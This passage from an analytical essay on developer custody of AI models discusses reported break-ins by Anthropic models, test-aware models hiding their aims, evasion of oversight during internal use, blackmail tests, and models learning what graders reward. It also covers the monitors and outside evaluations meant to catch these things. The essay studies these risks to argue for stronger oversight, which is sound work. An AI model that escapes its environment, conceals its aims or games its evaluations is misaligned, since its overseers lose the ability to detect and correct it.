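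None of this establishes that a model has hidden aims. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that investigators would find the same thing if a system were good at hiding its aims. Their argument is hard to test, which is a fair reason to be cautious about it, but these findings still can't rule out hidden aims.

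Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, and that a model without them passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a model with hidden aims would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If such a model would recognise the test and also pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, and passing a thousand more such tests would not change it.

### Models the public never sees

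A developer that withdraws a model from all customers can still use it internally. One of the four break-ins involved the research model that Anthropic had never released, so a product recall could not have affected it. That model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public by shelving its release, but shelving a release doesn't by itself stop staff from using a model.

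A misaligned disposition may be most dangerous when a developer uses the model internally. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, including work on the next model, so a flaw in the current model could affect every later product. OpenAI lists models evading oversight during internal use among the threats that could arise as models become more aware of their situation.

Governments have so far imposed few controls inside the companies. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American staff. It was meant to keep foreigners from accessing the models' abilities, so it did nothing about how the models behaved.

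Anthropic has since added monitors that halt tests and training runs when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also monitors nearly all internal use of its models as agents. METR is investigating the four incidents under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks and gives it access to records and staff. Apollo Research wants outside assessments of training runs to become standard, which could reveal a fault before a model is released. But outside evaluators can only report what they find, and unless a law or an agreement binds the company, its managers still decide whether to stop using the model.

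### What weaker models can teach

Defenders of custody can reply that misaligned systems probably won't all wait to act until they can win. Weaker ones will reveal bad dispositions clumsily, and developers can study and correct them while withdrawing a model still works. Anthropic calls the 2026 incidents "valuable warning shots".

Anthropic has tested its models for biased reasoning and retrained one to reduce it. Graders scored the models in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. Most older Claude models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. Anthropic also retrained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, using more tasks that reward accepting failure. The copy's score improved from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released version scored 4.1. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the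 earlier blackmail tests.

Hosting helps a developer observe misaligned dispositions in use and correct them for everyone, but researchers can often study dispositions without a host. The recent follow-up studies of subliminal learning used open-weight models, so researchers could dispute the result and check one another's work. A host that wants credit for the warnings should let outsiders study them too, as Anthropic did by publishing the full Mythos 5 record.

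Lower scores could also mean that models have learned what graders reward. Apollo Research raises this possibility about the general fall in visible misbehaviour, and its work with OpenAI on reward-seeking provides some support. This explanation is less likely for the biased reasoning scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them. The company now routinely tests models on similar scenarios before release, so future low scores will be somewhat less reassuring unless it keeps some tests entirely separate from its training decisions.

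The value of the warnings depends largely on how suddenly systems become able to resist withdrawal. If that ability develops gradually, people should see some early attempts at concealment fail, and a host could use custody to stop and investigate. If it appears all at once, the lessons from Mythos 5 may not apply to later systems. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

The objection does not support publishing weights, because nobody could withdraw a public copy of a misaligned model, even while the model was still weak. It does mean a host should act on much less evidence when a model appears to be concealing something than when it is merely reckless. A host that withdraws a model from customers should stop using it internally at the same time.
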